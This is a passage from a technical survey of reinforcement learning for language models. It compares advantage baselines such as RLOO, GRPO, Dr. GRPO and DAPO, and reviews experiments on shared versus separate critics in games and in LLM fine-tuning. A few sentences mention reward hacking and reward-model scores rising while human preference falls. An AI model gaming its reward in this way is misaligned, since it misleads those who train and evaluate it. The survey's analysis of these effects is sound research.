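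|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with a batch mean of 0.6 | $R_i - \bar{R}_{\text{batch}}$ | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| ReMax, greedy answer wrong | $R_i - R_{\text{greedy}}$ | 1 | 0 |
| RLOO | $R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$ | 1 | −0.33 |
| Dr. GRPO | $R_i - \bar{R}$ | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | $(R_i - \bar{R})/\sigma$ | 1.73 | −0.58 |

REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method, and its simplest baseline is the average reward over the whole batch. This baseline needs only one answer per prompt but doesn't account for differences in difficulty. The batch mean of 0.6 is far too high for a prompt the policy solves a quarter of the time. It would be too low for a very easy prompt, and nearly every answer would get a positive advantage. Ahmadian and colleagues describe a variant that averages all rewards since the start of training.

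ReMax generates one extra answer by always choosing the most likely token and uses its reward as the baseline. This greedy answer depends only on the prompt and the policy, so the baseline satisfies the condition in the proof. With right-or-wrong rewards, the baseline is a crude estimate because it can only be 0 or 1. If the greedy answer in the example had been right, the right answer would have received an advantage of 0 and each wrong answer an advantage of −1.

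RLOO leaves out the answer's own reward, so its baseline is independent of that answer and the gradient stays exactly right on average. Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Its baseline includes the answer's own reward, which breaks the independence condition, but the consequence is harmless:

$$R_i - \bar{R} = \frac{G-1}{G}\Big(R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j\Big).$$

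The Dr. GRPO advantage is the RLOO advantage times a constant (3/4 for four answers), so a higher learning rate can offset the difference.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. When $k$ of $G$ answers are right, $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, or about 0.43 in the example. Using the sample standard deviation, which has $G-1$ in the denominator instead of $G$, would give advantages of 1.5 and −0.5.

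### Groups in which every answer earns the same reward

If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, RLOO, Dr. GRPO and GRPO give each an advantage of zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to the policy gradient. GRPO would divide zero by zero in this case, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers is all right or all wrong with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight answers, this is under 1% at $p = 0.5$ but 43% at $p = 0.1$.

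*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies this formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 math problems, each with a success rate measured over 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B. Groups of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong for 44% of the problems, and groups of 64 for 17%. The model had failed or succeeded on all 64 recorded attempts for 11% of the problems.

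When all the answers in a group get the same reward, RLOO gives each an advantage of zero, but a critic can still provide a gradient. If it predicts 0.9 at the start of an easy problem and all eight answers are right, the first token of each gets an advantage of 0.1 at $\lambda = 1$. If the policy always fails or always succeeds on a problem, a perfect critic would also give zero. Groups with identical rewards waste computation and add noise, but they don't bias RLOO's gradient, because on average the updates from groups with both right and wrong answers make up for the missing ones.

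DAPO discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, and samples more prompts until the batch is full. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that this biases the advantages in the remaining groups. Right answers get advantages that are too small on hard prompts and too large on sufficiently easy ones, and dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias. For instance, when the policy solves a prompt 90% of the time, a right answer's true advantage is 0.1, but its Dr. GRPO advantage averages 0.28 in groups of four that contain both right and wrong answers.

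Discarding unanimous groups does not necessarily change the direction of the overall gradient. It raises a prompt's average update per remaining group but reduces the number of that prompt's groups in the same proportion. If the program fills the batch with fresh prompts from the same dataset, the expected step gets larger but keeps its direction.

### What division by the standard deviation changes

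Bay and Yearick derive the size of the update from one prompt with right-or-wrong rewards. Let $\bar{s}_+$ be the average gradient of the log-probability over the right answers, and $\bar{s}_-$ the average over the wrong ones. For the first gradient step on a batch, and leaving aside any KL penalty, the updates are

$$g_{\text{GRPO}} = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad g_{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = \sigma^2\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-).$$

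GRPO and Dr. GRPO both move the policy toward the right answers and away from the wrong ones, and both make their largest updates when the group is evenly split. As the group becomes more lopsided, the update shrinks faster under Dr. GRPO. With eight answers, $\sigma$ is 0.5 for an even split and 0.33 when one answer is right. If $\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-$ has the same length in both cases, the lopsided group's update is 66% as large as the even group's under GRPO and 44% as large under Dr. GRPO.

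GRPO gives relatively more weight to very easy and very hard questions, which Liu and colleagues call a difficulty bias. With large groups, Dr. GRPO increases the average success probability $p$, while GRPO increases the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Under GRPO's objective, raising the success rate on one question from 5% to 10% counts nearly twice as much as raising it on another from 50% to 55%. More samples would not make GRPO maximize the average success rate, so this bias differs from the effect of a bad baseline.

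Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, calculates how dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards affects each answer's advantage. If the group is large enough to measure the success rate $p$ precisely, a right answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. At $p = 0.1$ these are 3 and −0.33, so the rare successes get large positive advantages. At $p = 0.9$ they are 0.33 and −3, so the rare failures get large negative advantages.

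The tilt is weaker at the group sizes used in training, because the most extreme prompts often produce unanimous groups. Bay and Yearick looked at how much of the total update comes from Big-Math problems with success rates below 10% or above 90%. In the large-group limit, dividing by the standard deviation raises this share from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

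Whether the tilt is desirable depends on the goal. Lambert points out that removing the division reduces the weight of hard questions where only a few answers are right, and these may be the most valuable to learn from. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 0.99, compared with 0.88 for Dr. GRPO. But the simulation gave each prompt its own single parameter, so it left out the way progress on one prompt can help or hurt another in a language model.

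GRPO's original loss also divides each answer's contribution by its length, so each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer is penalized a tenth as much as each token in a 100-token wrong answer. According to Liu and colleagues, this favors short answers among the right ones and long answers among the wrong ones, which may explain some of the growth in answer length that people have taken as a sign of better reasoning. Dr. GRPO also drops this division. Several popular PPO implementations they examined normalize by length too, so length bias is not unique to training without a critic.

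### What one advantage per answer loses

If the policy makes a mistake in a proof, corrects it and reaches the right result, training without a critic reinforces both the mistake and the correction. This adds noise but not bias. If the mistake lowers the chance of success, answers that contain it will fail more often, so with enough samples training will make the mistake less likely overall. In longer answers, training has to separate the effects of more tokens this way.

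A simple formula shows how much a critic could help at $\lambda = 1$. With a reward of 0 or 1, a state of value $V$ and a baseline $b$, the average squared advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2 \mid s_t\big] = V(1-V) + (V-b)^2 .$$

Suppose a prompt has a value of 0.4, and halfway through an answer the value has risen to 0.9. A perfect critic gives an average squared advantage of 0.09 at that point. A baseline that stays at 0.4 gives 0.34. Even an imperfect critic reduces the noise there as long as its error is below 0.5, which is how far the value has moved since the prompt. (The formula ignores differences in the size of the log-probability gradient, which also affect the noise.)

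The critic helps less at the start of the answer. RLOO estimates the prompt's value from $G-1$ other answers, with a typical error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/(G-1)}$. At $p = 0.4$, this error is 0.28 for groups of four and 0.19 for groups of eight. A critic with larger errors at the prompt is a worse baseline there than RLOO's estimate, although it may still be better later in the answer.

At $\lambda = 1$, the final reward affects the advantage of every token, even with a perfect critic. Only bootstrapping can give most of the credit to the token where the value jumped. This is the benefit that critic-free methods most clearly lose, and it requires a more accurate critic than any other benefit does.

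*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) argues that critic-free training loses less than this account suggests. In a transformer, gradients from the loss at a later token flow back through attention to the internal states at earlier positions. The paper shows that if text generation were a differentiable process, with continuous actions and added noise, this backward signal would on average equal the gradient of the value function. Real token sampling blocks part of the signal, but the paper's bound on the missing part shrinks as the policy becomes more certain of its next token.

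The argument may help explain why critic-free training works on long answers, but it does not make a critic redundant. Without a critic, the gradients that flow back through attention still carry the same advantage for every token of the answer. PPO has the same backward pass, but its advantages can differ between tokens.

### More prompts or more answers per prompt

Group baselines have another cost, because every additional answer to one prompt uses computation that could have gone to a different prompt. Choi and colleagues derive the effect on gradient noise. Let a batch contain $B$ answers, $m$ for each of $n = B/m$ prompts. Answer $y$ to prompt $x$ contributes

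$$Z(x,y) = (R(x,y)-b(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Let $\Sigma_w$ be the average covariance of $Z$ among answers to the same prompt, and $\Sigma_b$ the covariance between the prompts' average gradients. Averaging over $m$ independent answers divides the within-prompt part by $m$, so one prompt's contribution has covariance $\Sigma_w/m + \Sigma_b$. Averaging over $n$ independent prompts then gives

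$$\text{Cov}(\hat{g}) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\frac{\Sigma_w}{m} + \Sigma_b\Big) = \frac{\Sigma_w}{B} + \frac{m\,\Sigma_b}{B}.$$

The gradient estimate from 512 answers has variance $(\Sigma_w + \Sigma_b)/512$ with one answer for each of 512 prompts, and $(\Sigma_w + 8\Sigma_b)/512$ with eight answers for each of 64 prompts. The second allocation has 64% more variance if the between-prompt part $\Sigma_b$ is a tenth of the within-prompt part $\Sigma_w$, and 4.5 times as much if the two parts are equal. A better baseline can reduce only $\Sigma_w$ because, by the proof above, a baseline does not change a prompt's average gradient.

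The result assumes that the baseline is equally good for every value of $m$. This is reasonable for a critic, which can supply a baseline for a single answer, but not for RLOO, whose baseline gets worse as the group shrinks and can't be computed when there are no other answers to average. A rough correction is to multiply the within-prompt part of RLOO's variance by $m/(m-1)$, the factor by which sampling error in the baseline raises the average squared advantage. The table shows the resulting variance for 512 answers, in units of $\Sigma_w/512$, assuming that $\Sigma_b$ is a tenth of $\Sigma_w$.

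| Answers per prompt | Prompts | Accurate fixed baseline | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 1.1 | – |
| 2 | 256 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 128 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 32 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

Under these assumptions, RLOO does best with about four answers per prompt. An accurate critic does best with one, and with eight it is barely better than RLOO as a baseline for the whole answer. More varied prompts would raise $\Sigma_b$ and favor fewer answers per prompt.

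Choi and colleagues tested the allocation effect on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model by comparing one answer per prompt with eight, using the same precomputed success rates as baselines in both cases. Eight answers per prompt gave noisier gradients at every optimizer step, and the gap was wider when the prompts came from several domains than when they were all mathematical. They estimated the noise from Adam's running averages over 20 training steps, which only approximates the gradient variance, so the test is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

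Two critic-free methods, RLOO and DAPO, were also compared in full training runs with 512 answers per step. RLOO used two answers for each of 256 prompts, and DAPO used eight for each of 64. Averaged over 17 benchmarks, RLOO scored 56.4 and DAPO 56.8 on Qwen3-4B, while RLOO scored 48.3 and DAPO 48.0 on OLMo-3-7B. RLOO performed about as well as DAPO despite its much poorer baseline, which fits the idea that prompt diversity made up for it. But DAPO also divides by the standard deviation and discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using more prompts with fewer answers each.

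## Experiments in games and simulated control

Researchers first compared shared and separate critics in video games and simulated robotics, mostly between 2018 and 2022. Their networks were small and started from random weights. Most experiments used one of three benchmarks. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, the policy controls the joints of a simulated body, such as a two-legged walker, and usually gets a reward at every step. In Atari, it plays old video games from the screen image. Procgen has 16 games with computer-generated levels, so researchers can train a policy on some levels and test it on others.

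### Direct comparisons

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) studied more than 50 implementation choices by training over 250,000 policies on five MuJoCo tasks. For the experiment on network design, they drew 4,000 random configurations per task, with shared and separate networks equally likely, and trained each configuration three times. They compared the 95th percentile of scores under each design, which is roughly the best score a developer could expect from 20 random configurations. Separate networks did better on four of the five tasks.

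These results may understate how well sharing works. Each shared configuration also had a randomly drawn weight for the value loss, from 0.001 to 100, and the extreme weights probably ruined many runs. The experiment also revealed a disadvantage of sharing that is unrelated to gradients. A shared trunk has to use one size for both the policy and the critic, but on HalfCheetah, a running task, the best policy networks had only 16 to 32 units per layer and the best critics had 256.

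The evidence from Procgen conflicts. Cobbe and colleagues compared PPO with shared and separate networks and concluded that sharing was critical. Garcin and colleagues found that separating the networks raised PPO's scores on both training levels and new ones. The separate networks also scored higher than a shared network with four times as many parameters, so extra capacity does not explain the result. Cobbe and colleagues had tuned their PPO settings, including the weight of the value loss, for a shared network, which may have put the separate version at a disadvantage. Neither paper resolves the disagreement, and whether separating the networks helps or hurts plain PPO on Procgen seems to depend on the implementation.

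### Training the policy and critic in phases

The standard version of Cobbe and colleagues' phased method, Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), has a separate critic, but the policy network also has its own value head. This extra head is used only to train the policy's trunk, not to compute advantages.

Training alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, the program collects about 65,000 game steps, computes advantages with the separate critic, and makes one training pass for the policy and one for the critic. It repeats this 32 times and stores all the states and value targets. The auxiliary phase then makes six passes over the stored data, about 2 million steps, and trains the policy's network on

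$$L^{\text{joint}} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(V_{\theta_\pi}(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}}\big)^2 + \beta\,\text{KL}\big[\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s_t),\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big]\Big],$$

where $V_{\theta_\pi}$ is the extra value head and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy just before the phase. The first term teaches the policy's trunk features that predict value, a step known as distillation. The second keeps the action probabilities where they were. The separate critic also gets more training in this phase.

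PPG learned faster than PPO in nearly every Procgen game. With PPG, Cobbe and colleagues could also vary how often each network reused its data. PPO did best with three passes over each batch. In PPG, a single pass was almost always best or close to best for the policy, while extra auxiliary passes helped up to about the sixth. The researchers concluded that PPO needs three passes only because its critic would otherwise get too little training.

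Their evidence for interference is less direct. Performance fell when auxiliary phases came too often, and they suspected that each phase disturbs the policy. But more frequent phases also train on smaller and less varied batches. Garcin and colleagues repeated an experiment that varied the amount of data in the auxiliary phase, and found that distillation improved the policy only when the batches were large and diverse. Lack of variety could therefore explain at least part of the drop in performance.

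The single-network version of PPG, which stops the value gradient from reaching the trunk during the policy phase, did almost as well as the version with two networks, so most of PPG's gain did not require a second set of parameters. The comparison with PPO still does not isolate the effect of interference, because PPG also changes how much training the policy and critic receive. Other researchers quickly adopted PPG. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), which covers a Procgen competition, reports that the top two teams in generalization both used variants of PPG.

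### Noise and separate training settings

Aitchison and Sweetser attributed the problems with sharing a network to noise. They motivated their method, DNA (dual network architecture), with a test in which a shared network was trained to fit a sine curve and a cosine curve. Noise on one curve spoiled the shared network's fit of the other when the networks had two hidden layers but not when they were shallower, so even in this simple test, sharing with a noisy task was not always harmful.

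They then measured gradient noise on three Atari games, using

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\text{tr}(\Sigma)\,/\,\|G\|^2},$$

where $G$ is the true gradient and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the gradient from a single sample. This is the length of the noise relative to the length of the gradient. At the end of training, it averaged 220.5 for the policy and 17.5 for the critic. Averaging over $B$ samples divides the noise by $\sqrt{B}$, so it would take about 49,000 samples to bring the policy's noise down to the length of its gradient, but only about 300 for the critic. In keeping with this, the policy trained best with the largest batch size they tried, 2,048, and the critic with the smallest, 256.

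DNA trains separate policy and critic networks with different batch sizes and values of $\lambda$, then distills the critic's predictions into the policy network under a KL penalty. It scored 252 on a five-game Atari benchmark. Removing one component at a time shows which components produced the gain.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full DNA | 252 |
| No distillation | 226 |
| Same batch size for policy and critic | 195 |
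| Same $\lambda$ for policy and critic | 191 |
| Basic PPO with one smaller network | 81 |

Much of DNA's advantage came from being able to use different settings for its two networks. Separation probably helped in other ways too, since every reduced version of DNA still scored far above PPO. But none of these tests removed both differences in settings at once or merged the networks while keeping everything else the same.

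In single runs on all 57 Atari games, DNA had a median score of 207 (100 is human level), compared with 155 for a PPO network of similar total size. On eight MuJoCo tasks, DNA did better than PPO on five and about the same on the other three. On Procgen, DNA scored 0.65, above PPO's 0.49 but below PPG's 0.75. Aitchison and Sweetser think PPG's large store of past data gives it an advantage in games with many levels.

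PPG gained from training its critic with repeated passes over the data, while DNA did best with a single pass for the critic and slightly worse with four. Both methods gained from choosing the critic's settings independently of the policy's, but the best settings seem to vary by task.

### Overfitting and what each network learns

In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argued early on that sharing causes overfitting, because a trunk that predicts values may learn to recognize its training levels. Their method, DAAC, uses separate networks and trains the policy's network to predict advantages instead of values. An extended version, IDAAC, also trains the policy's representation to ignore which level it is in, and it set a new record on Procgen. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledged that they had no firm theoretical argument for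 why predicting advantages helps. Garcin and colleagues later found that adding advantage prediction did not noticeably change performance.

The critic can also overfit. Moon and colleagues measured stiffness, the cosine between the value-loss gradients from two states. When stiffness is low, learning the value of one state does little to improve predictions for others, so the critic tends to memorize. In PPG's separate critic, stiffness fell as the number of training levels rose. With a fixed number of game steps, more levels mean fewer samples of each.

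Their remedy, Delayed-Critic Policy Gradient (DCPG), trains one shared network in the same two phases as PPG, but it trains the critic only in the auxiliary phase and holds the critic's predictions in place during the policy phase. The predictions were below the true values early in training but caught up later. Stiffness was also higher than in PPG.

Moon and colleagues trained each method on 200 levels of every Procgen game and tested it on new ones, with ten runs per method.

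| Method | Networks | When the value loss trains the policy's trunk | Test score (PPO = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | One | At every update | 100 |
| DAAC | Two | Never | 136.7 |
| PPG | Two | In auxiliary phases | 160.3 |
| DCPG | One | In auxiliary phases | 184.5 |

PPO and DCPG each use one network for both the policy and the value function, yet PPO had the lowest average score and DCPG the highest. On this benchmark, the schedule and data for the value loss mattered more than the number of networks. Some games reversed the average ranking, such as Miner, where PPO scored 9.2, PPG 7.6 and DAAC 4.4.

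DCPG's gain over PPG could have come from a better critic or from better features in the policy's trunk. To separate these explanations, Moon and colleagues added a second critic network, trained it as intensively as PPG's, and used it to compute the advantages, so that the delayed value loss only trained the policy's trunk. This version still generalized better than PPG, so better features account for at least part of the gain.

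Garcin and colleagues trained PPO on Procgen with shared and separate networks and estimated how much information each network's internal state carried about several quantities. The table shows how the estimates for the separate networks differ from those for the shared network.

| Information about | Policy's network | Critic's network |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the state comes from | −20% | +35% |
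| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one state to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

When the policy and critic had separate networks, the policy's network kept less information about the level and more about actions, as one would expect from Raileanu and Fergus's argument. It also carried more information about value, although it was not trained on a value loss. Garcin and colleagues traced this increase to the data. With a separate critic, the policy visited states whose images contained more information about value, and its network extracted about the same fraction of that information as when the two shared a network.

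The critic's influence on the data was generally harmful. Some extra training objectives improved the critic's predictions but produced worse policies, because the critic led the policy toward states that were useful for predicting value. Lower value error therefore does not guarantee a better policy, even when the policy and critic share no parameters.

### How inaccurate critics still help

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested whether critics learn the true value function. In the MuJoCo task Walker2d, the critic's predictions closely matched its training targets, even in states it had not trained on, but were off from the true values by about 50%. Both can happen because the targets are the critic's earlier predictions plus estimated advantages, so old errors can persist in them.

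Ilyas and colleagues then measured the noise in the policy gradient with three baselines: the critic, a more accurate value function fitted to 5 million samples, and zero. The more accurate function reduced the noise much more than the critic did. At the usual batch size of about 2,000 samples, the critic seemed to reduce the noise only slightly compared with zero. Yet policies trained with the critic earned almost ten times as much reward as policies trained without a baseline.

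These comparisons leave open whether a simpler baseline could replace the critic. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five control tasks, with ten runs per setting. It compared PPO with GRPO and with simpler critic-free baselines, such as the average return of the batch. PPO did substantially better on every task except CartPole, a short task in which the policy balances a pole on a cart. The critic-free methods all scored about the same. On CartPole, PPO often reached the maximum score and then collapsed, which tuning might have prevented.

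The contrast was sharpest on HalfCheetah, where none of the critic-free methods learned without discounting. GRPO learned there with a discount factor of 0.9, which reduced the weight of later rewards. HalfCheetah was the only task in which bad episodes did not end early. De Oliveira and colleagues argue that in the other tasks, early endings separate good episodes from bad ones clearly enough for one score per episode to be informative.

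The experiment gave GRPO a much weaker baseline than it has in language models. A language model can answer the same prompt eight times, but the groups here consisted of episodes from different random starting states. Larger groups did worse than groups of eight, perhaps because they mixed more unrelated episodes. PPO also updated its policy after 128 steps in each environment, while the critic-free methods updated only after whole episodes. On HalfCheetah, whose episodes last 1,000 steps, PPO therefore made about eight times as many updates from the same amount of data.

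PPO can update frequently partly because of the critic, since bootstrapping lets it learn from unfinished episodes. When de Oliveira and colleagues ran PPO on full episodes without bootstrapping, it did worse on Acrobot and failed to do well on HalfCheetah. On the longer tasks, the critic therefore seems to have helped largely by estimating later rewards, in addition to serving as a baseline.

### How far the results apply to language models

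Sharing a network between policy and critic probably helps a pretrained language model less than it helps a game-playing network. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that sharing mattered on Procgen because the input was images, and noted that it is often unnecessary with simpler input. Noisy value gradients can also do more damage to a pretrained trunk than to random weights. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* found that separate networks earned more reward in an early test on a language model, which is consistent with this.

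The difference in size makes the comparison with language models less certain. Garcin and colleagues tested networks of up to about 5 million parameters, and a language model with billions may have enough capacity for the features of both objectives. Cobbe and colleagues also normalized rewards, as did Aitchison and Sweetser, so their results may understate the interference in language-model runs with large, unscaled rewards.

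The evidence that critics are necessary transfers poorly to language models. Control tasks often give rewards throughout an episode, and an action's effects may show up within a few steps, so bootstrapping can help a lot. Aitchison and Sweetser got their best Atari results with $\lambda = 0.8$ for the advantages, and Andrychowicz and colleagues recommended 0.9 for MuJoCo. In Ahmadian and colleagues' language-model runs, reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$. De Oliveira and colleagues point to rewards given at the end, clear endings and strong pretrained policies as reasons critic-free methods work better on language models.

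The findings on memorization may transfer better. A language-model critic has to predict success on thousands of prompts from a few answers to each, much as a Procgen critic has to cover many levels with limited data. Training it repeatedly on the same answers could cause it to memorize them, whether or not it shares the policy's trunk. But PPG's schedule would be difficult to copy, because with 32 policy updates between auxiliary phases, a language-model run of 500 updates would have only 15 auxiliary phases, compared with about 48 in a full Procgen run.

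The game experiments provide no evidence about reward hacking, because the researchers trained and judged their policies on the same game score.

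## Experiments that compared shared and separate critics in language models

At least five published experiments have compared a shared critic with one that had its own trainable weights, using the same language model or a robot policy built on one. In the experiments from 2020 and 2023, sharing led to lower reward or worse answers. In those from 2024, 2025 and 2026, the shared critic did about as well as the separate one by the end of training. The experiments differ in many other ways, so sharing alone may not explain the worse results in the older ones.

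### Reward curves from an early summarization project

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI researchers trained models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. An earlier OpenAI project had used one network for both the policy and the critic. The researchers ran PPO with shared and with separate networks, and the separate networks reached a clearly higher reward. They thought early value updates had damaged the shared network.

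The training settings could have allowed such damage. The program made four passes over each batch, so the value loss could keep changing a shared trunk after PPO had clipped many of the tokens. But the timing of the damage would depend on the value head's starting weights, which scale the value gradient in Shen and colleagues' formula. The project's reward models started with random head weights with a norm of about 1, large enough to pass the full error to the trunk from the first step. The appendix on this comparison does not specify whether the shared value head started the same way.

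A bigger problem is that the comparison may have changed the critic's starting weights as well as whether it shared a network with the policy. The project's separate critics normally started as copies of the reward model, while a new value head on the policy's trunk has to learn to score summaries from scratch. The appendix lists starting from the reward model as an advantage of separate networks, but does not specify whether the separate critic in the comparison started that way.

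The critic's starting point could explain much of the gap, since it had a large effect on reward in the preliminary runs for *AlpacaFarm*. The summarization project also used $\lambda = 0.95$, so the first token of a 48-token summary got only about 9% of its signal directly from the final reward. The rest depended on the critic's predictions, so a good critic was especially valuable early in training. Starting the separate critic from the same supervised model as the policy would have removed this confound.

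The curves also show only the reward model's score. The researchers collected human ratings for their main results but report none for this comparison. They found elsewhere in the project that reward-model scores can rise while human preference falls, so the higher reward does not prove that using separate networks produced better summaries.

### One adapter or two

In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) looked for ways to run PPO with less memory. They trained a single model with two heads, one to predict the next token and one to score answers like a reward model. They then froze this model and compared PPO using separate adapters for the policy and the critic (Hydra-PPO) with PPO using one joined adapter for both (J-Hydra-PPO).

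GPT-4 graded each method's answers to 500 prompts per dataset on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers compared each method's grades with those of four others to calculate win rates, counting a tie as half a win. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, J-Hydra-PPO's win rate averaged 46.50% and Hydra-PPO's averaged 55.52%. With the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, the averages were 47.49% and 52.33%.

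| Model and data | J-Hydra-PPO, win rate | Hydra-PPO, win rate | Direct match: J-Hydra-PPO wins | Direct match: Hydra-PPO wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GPT-4-LLM (instructions) | 50.43 | 54.13 | 38.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama, Open-Source Assistant | 52.05 | 51.00 | 45.6% | 42.4% |
| Llama, summarization | 43.13 | 61.58 | 23.7% | 52.6% |
| Llama, StackExchange | 40.38 | 55.38 | 35.2% | 56.6% |
| OPT, GPT-4-LLM | 48.20 | 50.20 | 39.2% | 49.6% |
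| OPT, Open-Source Assistant | 46.78 | 54.45 | 39.0% | 47.0% |

The order reversed for Llama on the Open-Source Assistant data, a collection of chatbot conversations, but J-Hydra-PPO won the direct match by only 228 wins to 212, which could easily be chance. The gaps on summarization and StackExchange are far too large for chance differences between prompts to explain. Hydra-PPO's lead in the remaining rows is modest and could be partly due to chance.

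The tables give one result per method without any measure of spread, so they do not show how much results vary between training runs. Santacroce and colleagues found J-Hydra-PPO "highly unstable" and needed several attempts to find settings that worked. For every method, they kept the version with the highest reward during training, so the results compare good runs of each design and may understate how often the joined adapter fails.

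The grades also depend on the judge. GPT-4 graded Hydra-PPO's summaries higher than J-Hydra-PPO's, and Hydra-PPO also scored higher on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with reference summaries (29.3 versus 25.0). But PPO with two entirely separate networks beat J-Hydra-PPO in GPT-4's grades and scored slightly lower on ROUGE-1. The researchers also cut each answer at the first repeated five-word phrase before grading it. This may have hidden some damage on StackExchange, where both J-Hydra-PPO and PPO with separate networks learned to repeat themselves.

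On StackExchange, J-Hydra-PPO's joined adapter failed to raise even the reward it was trained to maximize, so reward hacking does not explain its poor result. When the researchers used J-Hydra-PPO's own reward model as the judge, the starting model beat the trained one by 54.0% to 45.6%. In the same test of Hydra-PPO, the trained model won by 89.0% to 11.0%.

Santacroce and colleagues suggest that joining the policy and the critic worsens PPO's usual instability. They did not test this against other explanations, of which there are at least three.

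One possible explanation is capacity. Every adapter had rank 128, so Hydra-PPO had twice as many trainable adapter weights as the joined version, and the researchers did not try a joined adapter of rank 256. The first stage of training offers some indirect evidence. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to both write and score answers had an average win rate of 48.50, compared with 48.55 for one trained only to write. In the OPT model, adding scoring lowered the win rate from 49.08 to 43.49. A large shared network can apparently learn both tasks, but this stage trained all the weights, and an adapter may have less capacity.

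The learning rate is another possible cause. In most Hydra-PPO runs, the policy's learning rate was 10 to 100 times the critic's. A joined adapter has one learning rate for both, so the critic's rate had to be much higher than in Hydra-PPO or the policy's much lower. The researchers could adjust the balance between the two only by changing the weight of the value loss.

The weight on the value loss may itself have damaged the policy. It was 3 in the two Llama runs with the longest prompts and 0.1 in all the others. Those two runs appear to be the ones on summarization and StackExchange, which also had the largest gaps between shared and separate critics. The higher weight could explain these gaps, but so could the longer texts, and the researchers did not vary the weight while keeping the dataset fixed.

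PPO with two separate networks averaged lower than Hydra-PPO for Llama (50.68) but higher for OPT (56.60), so these results do not establish whether sharing a frozen trunk lowers performance. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the trunk, because PPO with separate networks started from a different supervised model and a separate reward model.

### Two tests in which the shared critic kept up

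*ReFT* (2024) compares shared and separate critics on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The policy was CodeLLAMA with 7 billion parameters, which solved each problem by writing a short Python program. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a wrong number earned 0.1. In the standard design, the critic was a linear value head on the policy's trunk, and the value loss had a weight of 5. In the alternative, the critic was a separate network whose trunk started from the same weights as the policy. Because the separate critic did not start from a reward model, this comparison avoids the main confound of the summarization test.

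The policy with the shared critic solved 75.28% of the test problems, and the one with the separate critic solved 75.15%, a difference of about two problems out of 1,319. Supervised training alone reached 63.68%, so RL added more than 11 percentage points in both cases. The policy with the separate critic learned faster early on, but the one with the shared critic caught up.

The slower start fits OpenAI's account of early damage. In another experiment in *ReFT*, the accuracy of policies with a shared critic fell as soon as RL began and started to recover only around the eighth pass over the training problems. *ReFT* attributes the drop to the value head, which started with random weights and needed time to adjust. The paper does not report the same measurement for a separate critic, so some of the drop could come from inaccurate advantages, which any untrained critic produces, whether shared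 or separate.

A KL penalty may have kept the damage temporary. When the researchers removed it from the version with the shared critic, accuracy collapsed to zero. They did not report removing it from the version with the separate critic, which would have shown whether the value loss contributed to the collapse. The policy also had a very low learning rate and trained for 300 passes over the problems, which left plenty of time to recover from a bad start.

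*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) reports a similar result for OpenVLA, a robot policy built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The model receives a camera image and an instruction and outputs arm movements as tokens from the language model's vocabulary. The researchers trained it in a simulator with PPO to pick up objects and put them in the right place. Their value head was a three-layer network on the policy's trunk, and the actor and critic apparently shared one set of LoRA adapters, as in J-Hydra-PPO. Training with a separate critic that had its own transformer led to about the same reward.

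The adapters in this experiment had rank 32, a quarter of the rank in J-Hydra-PPO. This makes it less likely that a joined adapter fails just because it is too small. However, the comparison used two runs per design, and a robot policy's output is much easier to preserve than a chatbot's fluent text, because the policy only chooses a few numbers from 256 possible values at each step.

The researchers also tried predicting the value from different token positions. Predicting from the trunk's state at the first action token gave higher and more stable reward than predicting from the last token or from all the action tokens together. A baseline predicted at the last action token can bias the policy gradient, because the trunk has by then processed most of the action that the policy chose. The result therefore probably has little to do with interference.

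### SAPO, a shared critic for agents

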